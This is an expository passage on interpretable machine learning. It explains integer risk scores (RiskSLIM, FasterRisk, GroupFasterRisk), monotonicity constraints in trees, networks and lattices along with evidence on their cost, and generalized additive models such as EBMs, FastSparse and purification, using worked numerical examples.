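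RiskSLIM can prove that its solution is optimal because the logistic loss forms a smooth bowl over the possible weights. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. A cutting-plane method uses several such planes as an approximation of the loss that takes less computation. It solves the problem with this approximation, computes the true loss at the solution, adds the plane that touches the bowl there, and repeats. The approximation never exceeds the true loss, so its solution gives a lower bound on the best possible objective. The best true value so far gives an upper bound, and the search ends when the two bounds meet. The algorithm reads the training data only to compute a new plane, so extra cases add little computation.

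But the weights must be integers, so even the stand-in is hard to minimize, and each new plane makes it harder. On an artificial problem with 20 features and 50,000 cases, the standard method stalled in its 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours.

Ustun and Rudin's lattice version first allows fractional weights, which makes the stand-in easy to solve. If the solution gives a feature 2.4 points, the algorithm splits the problem into one part where that weight is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. It adds a plane only when it reaches an integer solution, and it discards parts by branch and bound, as CORELS does with rule lists. On the same artificial problem, it came within 10% of the best objective in nine minutes and found the optimum in just under four hours.

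A search that stops early still provides an optimality gap, which limits how much any other permitted score could improve the objective. If the best score so far has an objective of 0.40 and the lower bound is 0.38, no permitted score can improve the objective by more than 5%. With 20 minutes per problem and a limit of five features, RiskSLIM proved its score optimal on two of the six datasets. The gap was under 4% on two others, 9.7% on the income data and 27.8% on the e-mails. Ustun and Rudin describe the remaining gaps as small, but that description doesn't fit the e-mails well. On the income data, the adjusted-rounding method found a slightly lower loss than RiskSLIM, 0.383 against 0.385.

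A proof that a score is optimal on the training data helps a developer most when the score performs badly, because it shows that a longer search will not improve the fit and that the developer has to relax a constraint or find better features. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital and used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a score for seizures in intensive care. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes exact methods for this loss as less mature than those for least-squares regression.

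### FasterRisk

Liu and colleagues gave up the proof of optimality for speed in their algorithm, FasterRisk. It starts with a beam search for sparse models with fractional weights. The search tries each feature alone and keeps the ten best models, then tries adding every other feature to each of those and keeps the ten best again, repeating until it reaches the size limit. This assumes that a good five-feature model contains a good four-feature model, so the search can miss a pair of features that help only in combination.

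In its second step, FasterRisk builds a pool of alternatives to the best model. It swaps one feature for another, refits the weights, and keeps the result if its loss is within a set margin of the best model's. The usual margin is 30%, so some models in the pool may be noticeably worse than the best. On data about breast lesions, two scoring systems from the pool had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One gave three points for an age of 60 or over, while the other also gave a point from age 45. A doctor could choose between them on medical grounds.

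The pool is only a sample of the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a given class with a loss within a stated margin of the lowest. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) uses SLIM to search for the extremes of that set without listing all its members. This method can find, for example, the near-optimal scoring system that most favours one group of people over another.

FasterRisk's last step turns the weights of each model in the pool into integer points. It tries 20 multipliers, evenly spaced from 1 up to the value that makes the largest weight 5. For the weights 0.4 and 1.6 in the example above, the range runs from 1 to 3.125, and some multipliers are close enough to 2.5 to give the points 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4. For each multiplier, the algorithm rounds one weight at a time, up or down, so that later roundings can make up for earlier ones. It keeps the multiplier with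 the lowest loss as $m$ in the risk table, so users still see only integers.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from rounding. If $w$ holds the fractional weights and $w^+$ the rounded ones, the total loss $L$ satisfies

$$L(w^+)-L(w)\ \le\ \sqrt{n\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(\ell_i x_{ij})^2\,u_j(1-u_j)}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of case $i$, $u_j$ is the fractional part of weight $j$, and $\ell_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how steeply the loss on case $i$ can change. If the weights are already integers, every $u_j$ is zero and so is the bound. For the unscaled weights 0.4 and 1.6, $u_j(1-u_j)$ is 0.24. In the worst case the bound then allows the average loss to rise by about 1.1, which is more than the entire loss of a coin toss. It also covers only the rounding, so it gives no guarantee that the beam search found the best features.

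In tests with a 15-minute limit, RiskSLIM ran out of time on models with more than four features for census data and more than one feature for a set of credit records. FasterRisk finished within minutes and had the highest training and test AUC on all six datasets in the main comparison. RiskSLIM still did not match FasterRisk when given an hour.

FasterRisk's approximate search can beat RiskSLIM's exact one because the two methods choose from different sets of models. A point in RiskSLIM always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, while FasterRisk can use a smaller multiplier, as in CHADS₂.

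### Mortality scores for intensive care

The largest medical test of this family used scores to predict deaths in hospital among intensive-care patients. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) trained their scores on 30,238 patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They started from 49 variables that existing scores use, such as the highest heart rate in the first 24 hours. They then tested the scores on more than 100,000 patients treated at other American hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

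GroupFasterRisk adds two constraints to FasterRisk. The first is group sparsity, a limit on the number of variables. An ordinary sparsity limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, and each cut-off has its own weight, so a score with 40 weights could use 40 different measurements or ten measurements with four cut-offs each. The ten-measurement score is much less work for a nurse. GroupFasterRisk lets the user limit both the number of variables and the number of cut-offs.

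The other constraint prevents implausible patterns by making a variable's points only rise or only fall as the variable increases. GroupFasterRisk can impose it by requiring all the weights for the variable's cut-offs to have the same sign. Without it, the scoring system gave patients with a 3, the lowest possible score on a standard coma scale, a lower risk than patients with a 6. That pattern was in the data, but it contradicts medical knowledge. On the other hospitals' patients, the constraint raised the AUC of the ten-variable score from 0.840 to 0.844 and made less difference to scores with more variables.

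| Score | Variables | AUC, Boston patients | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | not available | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not available | 0.873 |

With ten variables, the new score matched the AUC of SAPS II, which has 17. SAPS II dates from 1993, so newer training data may explain part of the improvement. APACHE, which has 142 variables, had the best AUC, but Zhu and colleagues could not calculate the score for the Boston patients because the records lacked the reason for admission in a usable form. This problem is common with scores that have so many variables.

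Zhu and colleagues also report better calibration than the established scores on most measures. That comparison favours their scores, which they recalibrated on 2,000 patients from the test hospitals, while describing no such adjustment for the others. Their ten-variable score also performed poorly when trained on little data. Its AUC on sepsis patients elsewhere was 0.776 when trained on all the Boston patients, but 0.684 when trained only on the 3,505 with sepsis, below the 0.734 of OASIS.

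Training took at most two hours on a laptop, but the scores are larger than CHADS₂. The 15-variable score gives up to 13 points for age alone, and its table goes up to a total of 109. Staff could add up the points on paper, but few would do it in their heads.

### Scoring methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly change what the score is optimized for. Hospitals often act on a risk category, such as low, medium or high, and developers usually choose the points first and the cutoffs between categories afterwards. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) learns both together, as integers, with a minimum distance between cutoffs and a loss that can penalize some misclassifications more than others. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds on SLIM and RiskSLIM but optimizes net benefit, a measure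 of how useful the resulting decisions are. In its usual form, net benefit adds credit for each person correctly treated and subtracts a penalty for each person treated needlessly. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 10%, nine needless treatments cancel out one correct one.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds scores by boosting, which can capture nonlinear effects. Its classification scores needed on average 60% fewer rules than those of AutoScore, a popular tool that scales logistic regression weights by the smallest one and rounds them. Its scores for predicting the time until an event needed on average 16% fewer. Accuracy was competitive across the twelve datasets, which also included regression tasks. However, AutoScore is a fairly weak baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it sometimes produced an AUC below 0.5, meaning that higher scores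 went with lower risk.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) objects that AutoScore's totals can grow too large to memorise or use at the bedside, and that RiskSLIM and FasterRisk do not require every feature to count equally. Equal weights would be a return to Burgess's single points. Ustun and Rudin's results show that switching to single points after fitting ruins calibration, but an algorithm that chooses its features while restricted to single points may do better.

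### What integer points gain and lose

A person can calculate a short score without a computer and see what each fact contributes. If a clerk wrongly records a past stroke, a patient who should have two CHADS₂ points gets four, and the stated risk is 8.5% instead of 4.0%. Anyone with the card can find and correct the mistake. Short scores also have fewer entries to get wrong. Rudin points out that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms with over 130 entries will have at least one. About 5% of forms with five entries will.

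Cut-offs lose detail. CHADS₂ gives a patient of 74 no point for age, but gives patients of 75 and 95 the same point. More cut-offs would preserve more detail, but each needs another nonzero weight. The lost detail may reduce accuracy less than expected. When Zhu and colleagues divided each continuous variable into 100 ranges, the average AUC on held-back Boston patients was 0.828, compared with 0.840 for five ranges and 0.835 for four. The 100 ranges probably did worse than five because the finer divisions fitted noise. Cut-offs also let the predicted risk level off or change direction as a variable increases. Rudin says she knows of no model in healthcare or criminal justice where risk should change linearly with age.

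Adding points also leaves out interactions between features. In CHADS₂, a past stroke adds two points regardless of the patient's other conditions, so it always multiplies the odds by roughly the same amount. If stroke were especially dangerous in combination with diabetes, the score could not show it. A developer can give the algorithm a combined feature, such as "past stroke and diabetes", but 36 features form 630 pairs, and each pair included makes the search larger. A decision tree can represent such a combination without anyone listing it beforehand.

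## Monotonicity

A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature alone never lowers the prediction (increasing) or never raises it (decreasing). The rule in GroupFasterRisk that a variable's points may only rise or only fall is one such constraint. Monotonicity lets people rely on one fact about a model's behaviour without reading the rest of the model, though it doesn't shorten the model as sparsity does. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020; a different Liu from the one behind FasterRisk) gives the example of university admissions. If two students differ only in their test scores, it would seem unfair to prefer the one with the lower score, and a model that is increasing in the test score never ranks that student higher.

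### One feature and several

Write $t$ for the value of the chosen feature and $x_{-j}$ for the values of all the others. The model $f$ is increasing in feature $j$ if

$$f(x_{-j},t)\le f(x_{-j},t')\quad\text{whenever } t\le t',$$

for every possible $x_{-j}$. The inequality allows the two predictions to be equal, so a model that ignores the feature also satisfies the definition.

A model is increasing in several features if raising one or more of them never lowers the prediction. Checking one feature at a time is enough, provided the check covers every possible input. Checking one feature at a time around a single case can miss violations. Suppose a model gives a defendant a risk of 3 out of 10 if he has both a past conviction and a missed hearing, 2 if he has only one of them, and 4 if he has neither. For the defendant with both, removing either fact lowers the risk, as it should, but removing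 both raises it to 4. Liu and colleagues found a real example in a network trained on COMPAS data, with four features that were supposed to be monotone. For one defendant, plots of each feature showed no violation, yet lowering the features together raised the prediction.

Monotonicity is a weaker constraint than linearity. Every linear model is monotone in each feature, though the sign of the weight sets the direction, which may be wrong. A monotone model can jump or level off, as CHADS₂ does with age, where the score rises by one point at 75 and is otherwise flat.

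Monotonicity is a property of the model's formula, so it does not establish a causal effect. If a risk score rises with the number of medicines a patient takes, deleting a medicine from the record lowers the score, but taking the medicine away from the patient could make them sicker.

A feature's trend in the raw data can even be the reverse of its relationship with the outcome when other features are held fixed. Suppose 4% of mildly ill patients with few clinic visits die, compared with 2% of those with many visits. Among severely ill patients, the rates are 20% and 15%. More visits go with lower risk in both groups. But if 90% of patients with few visits are mildly ill, compared with 30% of patients with many visits, the overall death rates are 5.6% for few visits and 11.1% for many. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would wrongly constrain the model's predicted risk to rise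 with the number of visits.

### Isotonic regression

The simplest monotone model is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data. Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into four equal-sized groups by debt, and the default rates from the lowest debt to the highest are 2%, 6%, 4% and 9%. The lender wants fitted rates $g_1\le g_2\le g_3\le g_4$ that minimize

$$(g_1-2)^2+(g_2-6)^2+(g_3-4)^2+(g_4-9)^2.$$

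Only the second and third groups are out of order. If $g_2$ were below $g_3$, moving the two closer together would reduce the error, so the best fit makes them equal. The shared value that minimizes the squared error for 6 and 4 is their average, 5. The fitted rates are therefore 2%, 5%, 5% and 9%, with a total squared error of 2. If the new average had fallen below the first group's rate, the algorithm would have averaged all three groups, and it would have kept merging groups until none were out of order. When group sizes differ, larger groups count for more in the average.

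A straight line fitted to the same rates gives 2.4%, 4.3%, 6.2% and 8.1%, with a squared error of 8.7. The monotone fit is closer because its slope can vary, but it doesn't show that the third group defaulted less often than the second.

### Monotone trees

Isotonic regression in this form handles one feature. With several features, developers often use boosted trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost all let them choose, for each numeric feature, whether the prediction may only rise or only fall as the feature increases. When a tree splits on a constrained feature, the algorithm compares the predictions on the two sides and rejects the split if they are in the wrong order.

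Even if the algorithm rejects splits that break the constraint, later splits on other features can put two leaves in the wrong order, so it also limits the values of later leaves. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows with a small example that the choice of limit affects accuracy. Suppose the example's two features are debt and age, and only debt is constrained. The first split predicts 0.3 for low debt and 0.6 for high debt. LightGBM at the time used the midpoint, 0.45, as a ceiling for every later leaf on the low-debt side and a floor for those on the high-debt side.

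The tree then divides the high-debt borrowers by age and predicts 0.5 for the younger ones and 0.8 for the older ones. Suppose the right value for older borrowers with low debt is 0.7. The midpoint rule still caps their prediction at 0.45. A looser rule caps it at the lowest prediction on the high-debt side, which is 0.5. The exact rule compares borrowers only with others of the same age, so it sets the cap at 0.8 and the tree can predict 0.7.

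The looser rule takes little extra time, while the exact one can take up to twice as long in extreme cases. On census income data, Auguste and colleagues reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later. Their best method combined better limits with a penalty on constrained splits near the root, where a split restricts the most leaves.

All these rules guarantee monotonicity for every input, including values outside the training data, because every input lands in some leaf of each tree and a sum of increasing trees is itself increasing.

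### Monotone networks and lattices

In a neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the result through a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights between a feature and the prediction are zero or positive, raising the feature cannot lower the prediction. This guarantee also holds for every input, but the resulting models are very limited. Liu and colleagues point out that a ReLU network with only nonnegative weights is convex, so its output can climb more and more steeply but never level off. Min-max networks avoid this by dividing increasing weighted sums into groups, taking the largest sum in each group, and then taking the smallest of those results. In theory they can approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues say they do not work well in practice.

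A lattice stores predictions at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. Suppose a lender scales debt and missed payments from 0 to 1 and stores four values: 0.1 when both are low, 0.3 when only debt is high, 0.4 when only missed payments are high, and 0.9 when both are high. A borrower halfway along both scales gets the average, 0.425. The stored value never falls when either feature goes from low to high. Checking this takes four comparisons, which guarantee monotonicity for every input, including those between grid points. But a lattice with two points per feature needs $2^d$ values for $d$ features, which is more than a million for 20 features. Deep lattice networks combine many small lattices instead, though they still need many parameters to perform well.

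### Certifying an ordinary network

Another approach is to train an ordinary network with a penalty on slopes in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues estimate this penalty at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. The penalty can miss violations between the sampled points, so they add a separate check that covers every input in a stated range.

In a ReLU network with two layers, each hidden unit is either on or off, and its contribution to the slope is constant while it is on. The slope of the prediction with respect to feature $\ell$ is

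$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}=\sum_i z_i\,a_i\,w_{i\ell},$$

where $w_{i\ell}$ is the weight from the feature to unit $i$, $a_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output, and $z_i$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose three units contribute 2, 1 and −2.5. When all three are on, the slope is 0.5. If some permitted input turns on the first and third but not the second, the slope there is −0.5, so the network is not monotone.

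A solver searches for the lowest slope that any permitted input can produce. If that slope is zero or more, the network passes. Otherwise the developer raises the penalty, retrains the network and checks again. The solver can stop early once it proves that the slope cannot fall below zero.

An exact search becomes impractical with around a thousand on-off variables. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check the layers two at a time, because a chain of monotone pieces is monotone. A network can be monotone even when one of its pieces is not, so they also train every piece to pass the check. They report higher test accuracy than deep lattice networks. The certificate covers only the input ranges the developer chose, so a network certified for incomes up to $200,000 may behave differently at $300,000. More recent work on this kind of verification includes *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural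 Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026).

### What the constraint cost in five credit datasets

In the preprint *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much accuracy boosted trees lose under monotonicity constraints when predicting default or bankruptcy. He trained constrained and unconstrained models on five public datasets with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, using the same training and test cases, features and candidate settings for both. He then resampled the test cases 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of each difference in accuracy.

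The table gives Koklev's results as relative changes, so a 2% loss would take an AUC of 0.80 to 0.784. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so a higher score is worse. The first two columns of results are averages over the three libraries. For the last column, Koklev reversed every constraint and used only XGBoost.

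| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | AUC loss | Brier score increase | AUC loss, wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Polish bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

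Individual changes in AUC ranged from a 0.5% gain (CatBoost on the German data) to a 2.9% loss (LightGBM on the Polish data). The gain may be due to chance, since the German test set had only 300 cases and the confidence interval included zero. On the two largest datasets, the loss was about 0.2% or less with every library.

AUC alone understates how much the constraints hurt performance on the Polish data. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and the constrained models lost 14–16% on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that focuses on finding such rare cases. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of that size. Some of the constraints may also have been wrong. For example, a high ratio of current assets to short-term debts usually indicates safety, but it can also mean that a company has stock it cannot sell.

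In the wrong-sign test, Koklev reversed the signs of his constraints, and XGBoost's average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. This shows that the constraints bind and supports them as a set, but it doesn't show that each one is right. On the Taiwanese data, he required risk to rise with the credit limit, though banks may well give higher limits to safer customers. He also constrained marital status, even though its numbers are only category codes.

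Koklev split each dataset into training and test cases only once, so his intervals don't show how much the results would vary with different training cases. The two largest datasets also have the fewest features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of a simpler problem.

### Why a small cost can mean little

A constraint may barely hurt performance because it is right or because the model doesn't need the feature. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, derives a simple bound from the second possibility. A model that ignores a feature gives the same prediction whatever the feature's value, so it satisfies a monotone constraint in either direction.

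Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of all available models, $\mathcal{H}_{\text{mono}}$ those that obey the constraint, and $\mathcal{H}_{\text{drop}}$ those that ignore the constrained features. The models that ignore the features all obey the constraint, so

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{drop}}\subseteq\mathcal{H}_{\text{mono}}\subseteq\mathcal{H}.$$

Write $R^*$ for the lowest error available in a class. A larger class offers at least as many choices, so its lowest error cannot be higher:

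$$R^*(\mathcal{H})\le R^*(\mathcal{H}_{\text{mono}})\le R^*(\mathcal{H}_{\text{drop}}).$$

Subtracting $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ from each part gives

$$0\le\text{cost of the constraint}\le\text{cost of dropping the features}.$$

This holds for any measure of error. The constraint can increase error by exactly as much as dropping the feature would. Suppose a switch is on in half the cases, and the outcome occurs whenever it is off and never when it is on. A model whose prediction can only rise when the switch is turned on gets half the cases wrong, as does a model that doesn't use the switch at all.

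Kriuk tested the bound on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, classed in increasing severity as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires. He constrained the direction of the effects of temperature, humidity, wind and rain, estimating each direction from the training data. He measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each kind of fire equally, even though 89% of the records are wildfires.

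| Available features | Without constraint | With constraint | Without weather features | Cost of constraint | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and coordinates | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.7028 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
| Weather only | 0.7358 | 0.3888 | 0.3132 | 0.3470 | 0.4226 |

When the model had the latitude and longitude of each fire, the weather constraints reduced performance by 0.0473. Without the coordinates, the same constraints reduced it by 0.3470, more than seven times as much, and left the model only slightly better than always predicting a wildfire. This suggests that the constraints removed 82% of the weather's value to the model. The coordinates had hidden this problem because a model can learn where severe fires happen without using the weather much, so the first result alone could make the constraints look nearly right.

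The figures come from random splits, in which test fires can be close to training fires. When Kriuk tested on separate blocks of land 2 degrees wide, leaving out the weather lowered the score by only 0.0427, and adding the constraint lowered it by 0.0179. The bound also applies to the best model in each class, but training may find a worse one. In 18 of 318 comparisons, the more restricted model scored higher than the less restricted one, by up to 0.0220. Kriuk therefore regards any decrease smaller than 0.0220 as too small to interpret, including the 0.0179 for the constraint.

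He recommends reporting how much performance a model loses when the constrained features are dropped, alongside how much it loses from the constraint. Koklev did not do this, but his results with reversed constraints are a partial substitute. A model that ignores the features also satisfies the reversed constraints, so dropping the features must reduce performance at least about as much as reversing the constraints. On Give Me Some Credit, dropping the six features would therefore lose at least about 21% of the AUC, while the proper constraints lost only 0.2%. This is good evidence that most of the constraint directions are right. On the Polish data, the proper constraints lost 2.3% with XGBoost and the reversed ones about 3.7%, so the directions have much less support.

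### Risks that rise at both ends

Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous. Suppose the death rates in four equal groups, from the lowest pressure to the highest, are 12%, 5%, 4% and 10%. An increasing isotonic fit changes them to 7%, 7%, 7% and 10%, which gives patients with dangerously low pressure the same predicted risk as healthy ones.

Koklev advises leaving features with a U-shaped relationship to risk unconstrained, such as age in credit data. A developer can also replace blood pressure with two features, such as the amount below 110 and the amount above 140, and require risk to rise with each. The model can then account for the dangers of both low and high blood pressure, but this depends on someone choosing the two limits well. GroupFasterRisk's monotonicity rule would also exclude a U-shape, so a hospital should not apply it to every measurement by default.

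### Risks that treatment has lowered

Medical records usually show how patients fared after treatment. Suppose death rates rise with blood pressure from 4% to 6% to 9%, then fall to 5% in the highest group because doctors treat those patients at once. The isotonic fit is 4%, 6%, 7% and 7%. The constraint removes the misleading fall, but it cannot recover the highest group's untreated risk, which might be 15%. It also lowers the third group's estimate, which may have been right. Treatment also made asthma look protective in a well-known set of pneumonia records.

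Whether the original pattern is a mistake depends on how the hospital will use the model. If the hospital wants to estimate how many deaths to expect under current care, 5% is the right figure for the highest group. But relying on either 5% or 7% to decide who can safely go home without treatment could be fatal. That decision requires evidence about untreated patients, which a monotonicity constraint does not provide.

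### Correlated inputs

A monotonicity constraint applies to one input while the others stay fixed, but in practice inputs often change together. Suppose a lender requires predicted risk to rise with debt but leaves the ratio of debt to income unconstrained. When a borrower takes on more debt, both inputs rise. The model could add risk for the debt and subtract more for the ratio, so predicted risk would fall even though the model satisfies the constraint. If income is also an input, no real borrower could change debt without changing income or the ratio too.

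The lender can avoid this by constraining the ratio too, or by leaving it out. If the correlation is looser, as with fires and their coordinates, there may be no formula that reveals the problem, but a developer can still test realistic changes in which all the related inputs move together, and compare how much the constraint reduces accuracy with and without the unconstrained features.

### Noise and findings

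In the lender's four groups, the constraint replaced default rates of 6% and 4% with 5% for both. If each group has 100 borrowers, the difference is two defaults, which would often arise by chance. If the lender has good independent reason to think that more debt doesn't make people safer, the constraint adds information that the sample is too small to provide. The constraint also helps when a group has no data. If the lender had no borrowers in the third group, a monotone model would still have to put that group's rate between 6% and 9%, the rates of the groups on either side.

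With 10,000 borrowers in each group, 600 in the second and 400 in the third would default, and chance would almost never produce that gap. Perhaps the lender sold the second group a worse loan, or a clerk recorded some of the debts in the wrong column. The constrained model would predict 5% for both groups, and anyone who saw only that model would have no reason to investigate.

Koklev recommends comparing the model's curves with and without constraints, and leaving out constraints that conflict with important patterns. His plots for the Taiwanese data show the constraint removing what he calls spurious dips in the curve for late payments. The plots show that the constraint worked, but not that the dips were spurious. To find that out, the lender has to look at the borrowers in the dips, and perhaps collect more data on people like them.

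## Decomposability into additive parts and sub-models

Decomposability lets people read a whole model one piece at a time, whereas monotonicity guarantees one fact about it. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every part, including the inputs, makes intuitive sense. Rudin and colleagues use the term for models that divide into sub-models.

A linear model with obscure features can be decomposable by Rudin's definition but not by Lipton's. Suppose a hospital predicts readmission from 0.8 times a statistical blend of 20 blood tests, minus 0.5 times the logarithm of a ratio of two enzymes, plus 0.3 times a column that a software supplier has labelled "index 7". The model is a sum of three parts, so it meets Rudin's definition. But a nurse who sees that the blend added 1.6 to a patient's score still can't tell what is wrong with the patient. Lipton's definition excludes models with anonymous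 or heavily engineered features for this reason.

The hospital tree with 500 leaves has the opposite problem. Each question in it is easy to understand, but the tree has no separate part for blood pressure, because the effect of the answer to a blood pressure question depends on the answers before it.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve per feature and adds up their heights:

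$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted average outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The link function $g$ puts the prediction on a scale on which the terms can be added. For a probability, $g$ is usually the logarithm of the odds, as in a scoring system. Suppose the constant is −3, an age of 80 adds 1.2 and normal blood pressure subtracts 0.2. The total is −2, which converts to a risk of 12%.

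If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is a linear model. If the curves are step functions with a few small integer weights, it is a scoring system. A GAM can also use curves that fall and then rise, so it can represent the danger of both low and high blood pressure without anyone choosing cutoffs in advance.

The traditional way to fit a GAM is to fit smooth curves one at a time, each to whatever the others leave unexplained. Smoothness can hide real patterns. Rudin and colleagues mention a jump in mortality at around retirement age, found by Lou and others in 2012, that a smooth curve would have blurred.

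### Training by cyclic boosting

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an open-source method from Microsoft, builds the curves from small decision trees. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021) describe the algorithm in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*. It first sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. It then fits a shallow tree using only the first feature, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate such as 0.01, and adds the result to that feature's curve. Next, it fits a tree to the remaining error using only the second feature, and so on. After the last feature, it starts another round from the first.

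*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) recommends up to 5,000 rounds, with 100 trees averaged at each step, so a single feature can accumulate half a million trees. Ordinary boosting with that many trees would produce a black box, but an EBM's trees for age all depend on age alone, so they add up to one table with a value for each age bin. A user can read this table as a curve without looking at the trees.

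*InterpretML* (2019), which describes the software, explains that the order of the features doesn't matter because the learning rate is low. Suppose two features are exact duplicates and each tree can capture all the remaining effect. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first feature is credited with half the effect, its duplicate with half of what remains, and so on, until the first has two-thirds of the total. With a rate of 0.01, the final shares are 50.3% and 49.7%.

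### Training by sparse optimization

An EBM usually gives every feature a curve with many small steps. FastSparse, a 2022 method from the group behind FasterRisk, looks for a GAM with few steps. It turns each measurement into yes-or-no features, one per cut-off, and builds the curve from those:

$$f_j(x_j)=\sum_k c_{jk}\,\mathbb{1}[x_j>\theta_{jk}]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, $\theta_{jk}$ is a cut-off, and $c_{jk}$ is the height of the step there. The objective is the average loss plus $\lambda$ for every nonzero step, whatever its height. The algorithm adjusts one step at a time and also tries swapping a step in the model for one outside it.

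Most of the work lies in finding the best height for each candidate step. FastSparse saves time by offering the exponential loss, $e^{-ys}$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ is 1 for a death and −1 for a survival. Suppose that patients over 75 who died currently contribute 0.09 to the average loss, and that patients over 75 who survived contribute 0.04. A new step of height $c$ at 75 multiplies the deaths' contribution by $e^{-c}$ and the survivors' by $e^{c}$. The total is lowest at

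$$c=\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.09}{0.04}\approx 0.41,$$

where each group contributes 0.06. The loss falls from 0.13 to 0.12, so the algorithm adds the step only if $\lambda$ is below 0.01. The logistic loss has no such formula. For that loss, FastSparse computes a quick lower bound on what a change could achieve and skips the step if even the bound would not justify the penalty.

The designers report that FastSparse is generally two to five times as fast as earlier methods of this kind. FastSparse does not prove that its model is optimal, because reaching a better one might require several exchanges at once.

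### What one-feature curves miss

A GAM cannot represent an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two switches is on. Write $s(a,b)$ for the score when the switches are in positions $a$ and $b$, with 1 for on and 0 for off. In any model that adds one curve per switch,

$$s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(0,1)+s(1,0),$$

because both sides contain the same curve values. A correct classifier needs negative scores on the left and positive ones on the right, which is impossible. If the four combinations are equally common, training with the logistic loss produces two flat curves and a probability of 50% for everyone. Anyone who looked at the flat curves would conclude that neither switch mattered.

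A two-feature term solves the problem. It is a table with a value for each combination of the two features, which software can display as a heatmap. If the table holds −3 when the switches match and 3 when they differ, the model predicts a probability of about 5% for matching switches and 95% for differing ones.

Choosing which pairs to include is difficult because 46 features form 1,035 pairs. EBMs use a method that Lou and others published in 2013, which ranks pairs by how much they reduce the error left after fitting the one-feature curves. To estimate that reduction, the method splits each feature of a pair once and fits the four resulting groups. It would rank the pair of switches first. But if the outcome depended on whether an odd number of three switches were on, no pair would help, and the model would need a three-feature term, which can't be plotted as a flat map.

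### Purification

Once a model has a two-feature term, very different curves can give the same predictions. Suppose a lung-disease score is 0 for people with no exposure to smoke or asbestos, 2 for smoking alone, 1 for asbestos alone and 7 for both. Two versions of the model give exactly these scores. One adds 2 for smoking, 1 for asbestos and an extra 4 for the combination, which suggests that the two hazards make each other worse. The other adds 6 for smoking and 5 for asbestos, then subtracts 4 for anyone with at least one exposure, which suggests that the hazards overlap.

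Purification, a procedure that Lengerich and others published in 2020, removes the ambiguity. It requires the two-feature term to average zero across the patients at each value of either feature, and it moves any nonzero average into the one-feature curves.

Suppose the four combinations are equally common. In the version that adds 4 for having both exposures, the interaction term for smokers is 0 without asbestos and 4 with it, so it averages 2. Purification moves this 2 into the smoking curve, which raises the effect of smoking to 4 and leaves −2 and 2 in the table for smokers. The same step for asbestos raises its effect from 1 to 3. The table now holds 1 for people with both exposures or neither and −1 for people with exactly one, and the constant absorbs the rest. The version that subtracts 4 gives the same result.

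This solution depends on who the patients are. If only 10% of both smokers and non-smokers have worked with asbestos, the purified effect of smoking is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 instead of 4. A hospital near a shipyard and one in a farming town could therefore publish different effects of smoking for the same model.

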